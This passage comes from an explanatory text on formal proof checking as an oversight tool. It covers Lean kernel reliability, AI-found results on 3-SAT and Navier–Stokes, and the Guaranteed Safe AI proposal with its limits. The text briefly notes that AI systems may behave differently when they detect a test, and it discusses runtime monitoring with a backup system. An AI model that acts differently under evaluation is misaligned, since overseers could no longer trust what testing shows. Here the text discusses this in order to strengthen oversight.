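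The main defence is to have different people write several kernels independently, so that a false proof has to get past all of them. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to the official kernel. It is written in Lean itself, so people can prove things about the checker. Comparator can now run nanoda alongside the official kernel, and the public Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs, ranking them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. AI models also help to find flaws. Patrick Hulin found another one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it in the same month (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026).

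A flaw in a kernel is much easier to deal with than KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones. In a kernel, unlike in the Go network, programmers can find the faulty lines, correct them and run every old proof through the new version.

### A widely held belief refuted

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each involving at most three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Some algorithms are faster than trying them all, but if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the number of steps must still grow at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero.

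If δ is 0.25, a problem with 400 variables takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps, far too many for any computer. A hypothetical algorithm that needed 2^√n steps would solve the same problem in about a million. The number of steps therefore depends heavily on whether the exponent grows in proportion to n.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a machine-checked Lean proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes this result and the simpler proofs that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

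Many computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis in order to show that other problems are hard, and it no longer supports those results. If engineers had built the hypothesis into a prover as a fact, there would have been no reason for the prover to search for the algorithm. Lean's kernel contains the rules of logic but none of the field's beliefs about which problems are hard. People can add such a belief as an assumption, but the second check will then list it.

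The simpler proofs matter for oversight because a checked proof can show that a result is true without helping anyone understand why. People had to do more work to get an explanation they could follow.

### A proof of the statement as written

The other famous results of 2026 concern the Navier–Stokes equations for viscous fluids:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,

together with the condition that the fluid cannot be compressed. Here u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f a force from outside. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

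OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it, according to the Live Science article *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Because of that check, people can trust the result without trusting the agents.

The proof uses the force f. Anyone can pick a flow, calculate the left side of the equation and call the result f, which is the residual from the section on physics-informed networks. In OpenAI's construction, f can be nonzero, but the hard part is meeting the requirement that it stay smooth while the speed becomes infinite.

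The flow is a vortex that shrinks into an ever thinner column. At time τ before the blow-up, the column's radius is roughly proportional to τ^(1/2) and its speed to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 0.01. If h is 0.005, then when τ has fallen by a factor of 10,000, the column is 100 times thinner and the fluid about 105 times faster. Around the column, the force needed to sustain this flow would become infinite. The construction therefore adds small oscillating pulses there, whose motion supplies the missing force from within the fluid.

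The official prize statement allows a smooth outside force in a proof of blow-up, so OpenAI's proof settles the problem as written. But many mathematicians cared most about the case with no outside force. On November 20 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up in that case. With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions, as Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. The physics-informed networks used to search for unstable singularities had produced only unproven candidates.

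Using the force was not dishonest, and it appears openly in the theorem. But a checker could not have shown that the theorem left out the case mathematicians cared about most. The Lean Language Reference likewise separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. The meaning can be surprising even in simple cases. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

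People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, but that is far less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's main theorem takes a few lines, while the paper is about 165 pages long.

### From theorems to programs

The same method can check software, if someone can state as a theorem what a program should do. A presentation from Lean (2026) includes a theorem that compressing any data with a particular program and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful because it covers every input within the size limit. But a pair of programs that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. To rule that out, someone would have to add a requirement about the size of the compressed data.

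A proof about a program also applies to the program as written. To rely on the proof when the program runs, we have to trust the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this kind of checking to what AI systems do in the world. Their design has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
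- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or at least a reliable bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The shield for the water tank in the previous section has small versions of all three: the range of possible flows, the rule about the water level, and the program that works out which actions are safe. As with Lean, nobody needs to understand how the AI works internally.

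Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers may miss failures and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

They rank versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

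| Part | A weak version | An intermediate version | A very strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can interpret | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
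| Verifier | Improvised tests | Automated searches for failures | A proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Their examples show how much the difficulty varies. For translating a program from one language to another, the specification is mainly that both versions behave the same way, and the world model only has to cover the possible inputs and attackers. For a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. They point out that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough for questions like this, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

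### Is the world too complex to model?

Lean needs no world model, because the truth of a mathematical theorem doesn't depend on the physical world. Critics of guaranteed safe AI can object that the physical world is too complex and chaotic to model formally with accuracy. A valid proof about a wrong model wouldn't guarantee safety in the real world. For example, a following distance that was proved safe may be too short if the front car brakes harder than the formula assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to this objection.

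They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, it should do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This avoids overstating the guarantee, but the guarantee may be weak. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guaranteed probability is 99% after ten steps and only 37% after a thousand. Someone also has to estimate ε, which is hardest in unfamiliar situations, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

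They next reply that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This is less convincing, because the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people cannot read or verify. An AI could also do great harm by accident because its predictions were wrong.

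Finally, they argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems to be their best reply, because regulators and the public can dispute a written assumption, such as the braking figure for self-driving cars. This argument supports the method as an aid to oversight, but it does not show that anyone can write a good enough model for an AI that deals with people all day.

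Dalrymple and colleagues suggest dealing with human behaviour by listing everything a person might do and requiring safety in every case, without predicting which will happen. This makes the system too cautious, like a self-driving car that always allows for the possibility that the car in front will stop instantly.

They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup when events contradict the model. Engineers could approve the system for a short period at a time, which keeps n small. But a hundred approvals of ten steps each add up to a thousand steps, so the risk returns unless the monitoring catches the model's errors.

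### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas may come from the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research and employed Dalrymple when the paper appeared. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems, including those that control physical equipment. It is accepting applications for work on cybersecurity. Several of its projects on mathematical theory have closed, including one on the core representation for the whole approach, while others continue, such as a project at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents.

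Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because people designed the software and can describe it far more exactly than they can describe a cell or a crowd. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into even formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.
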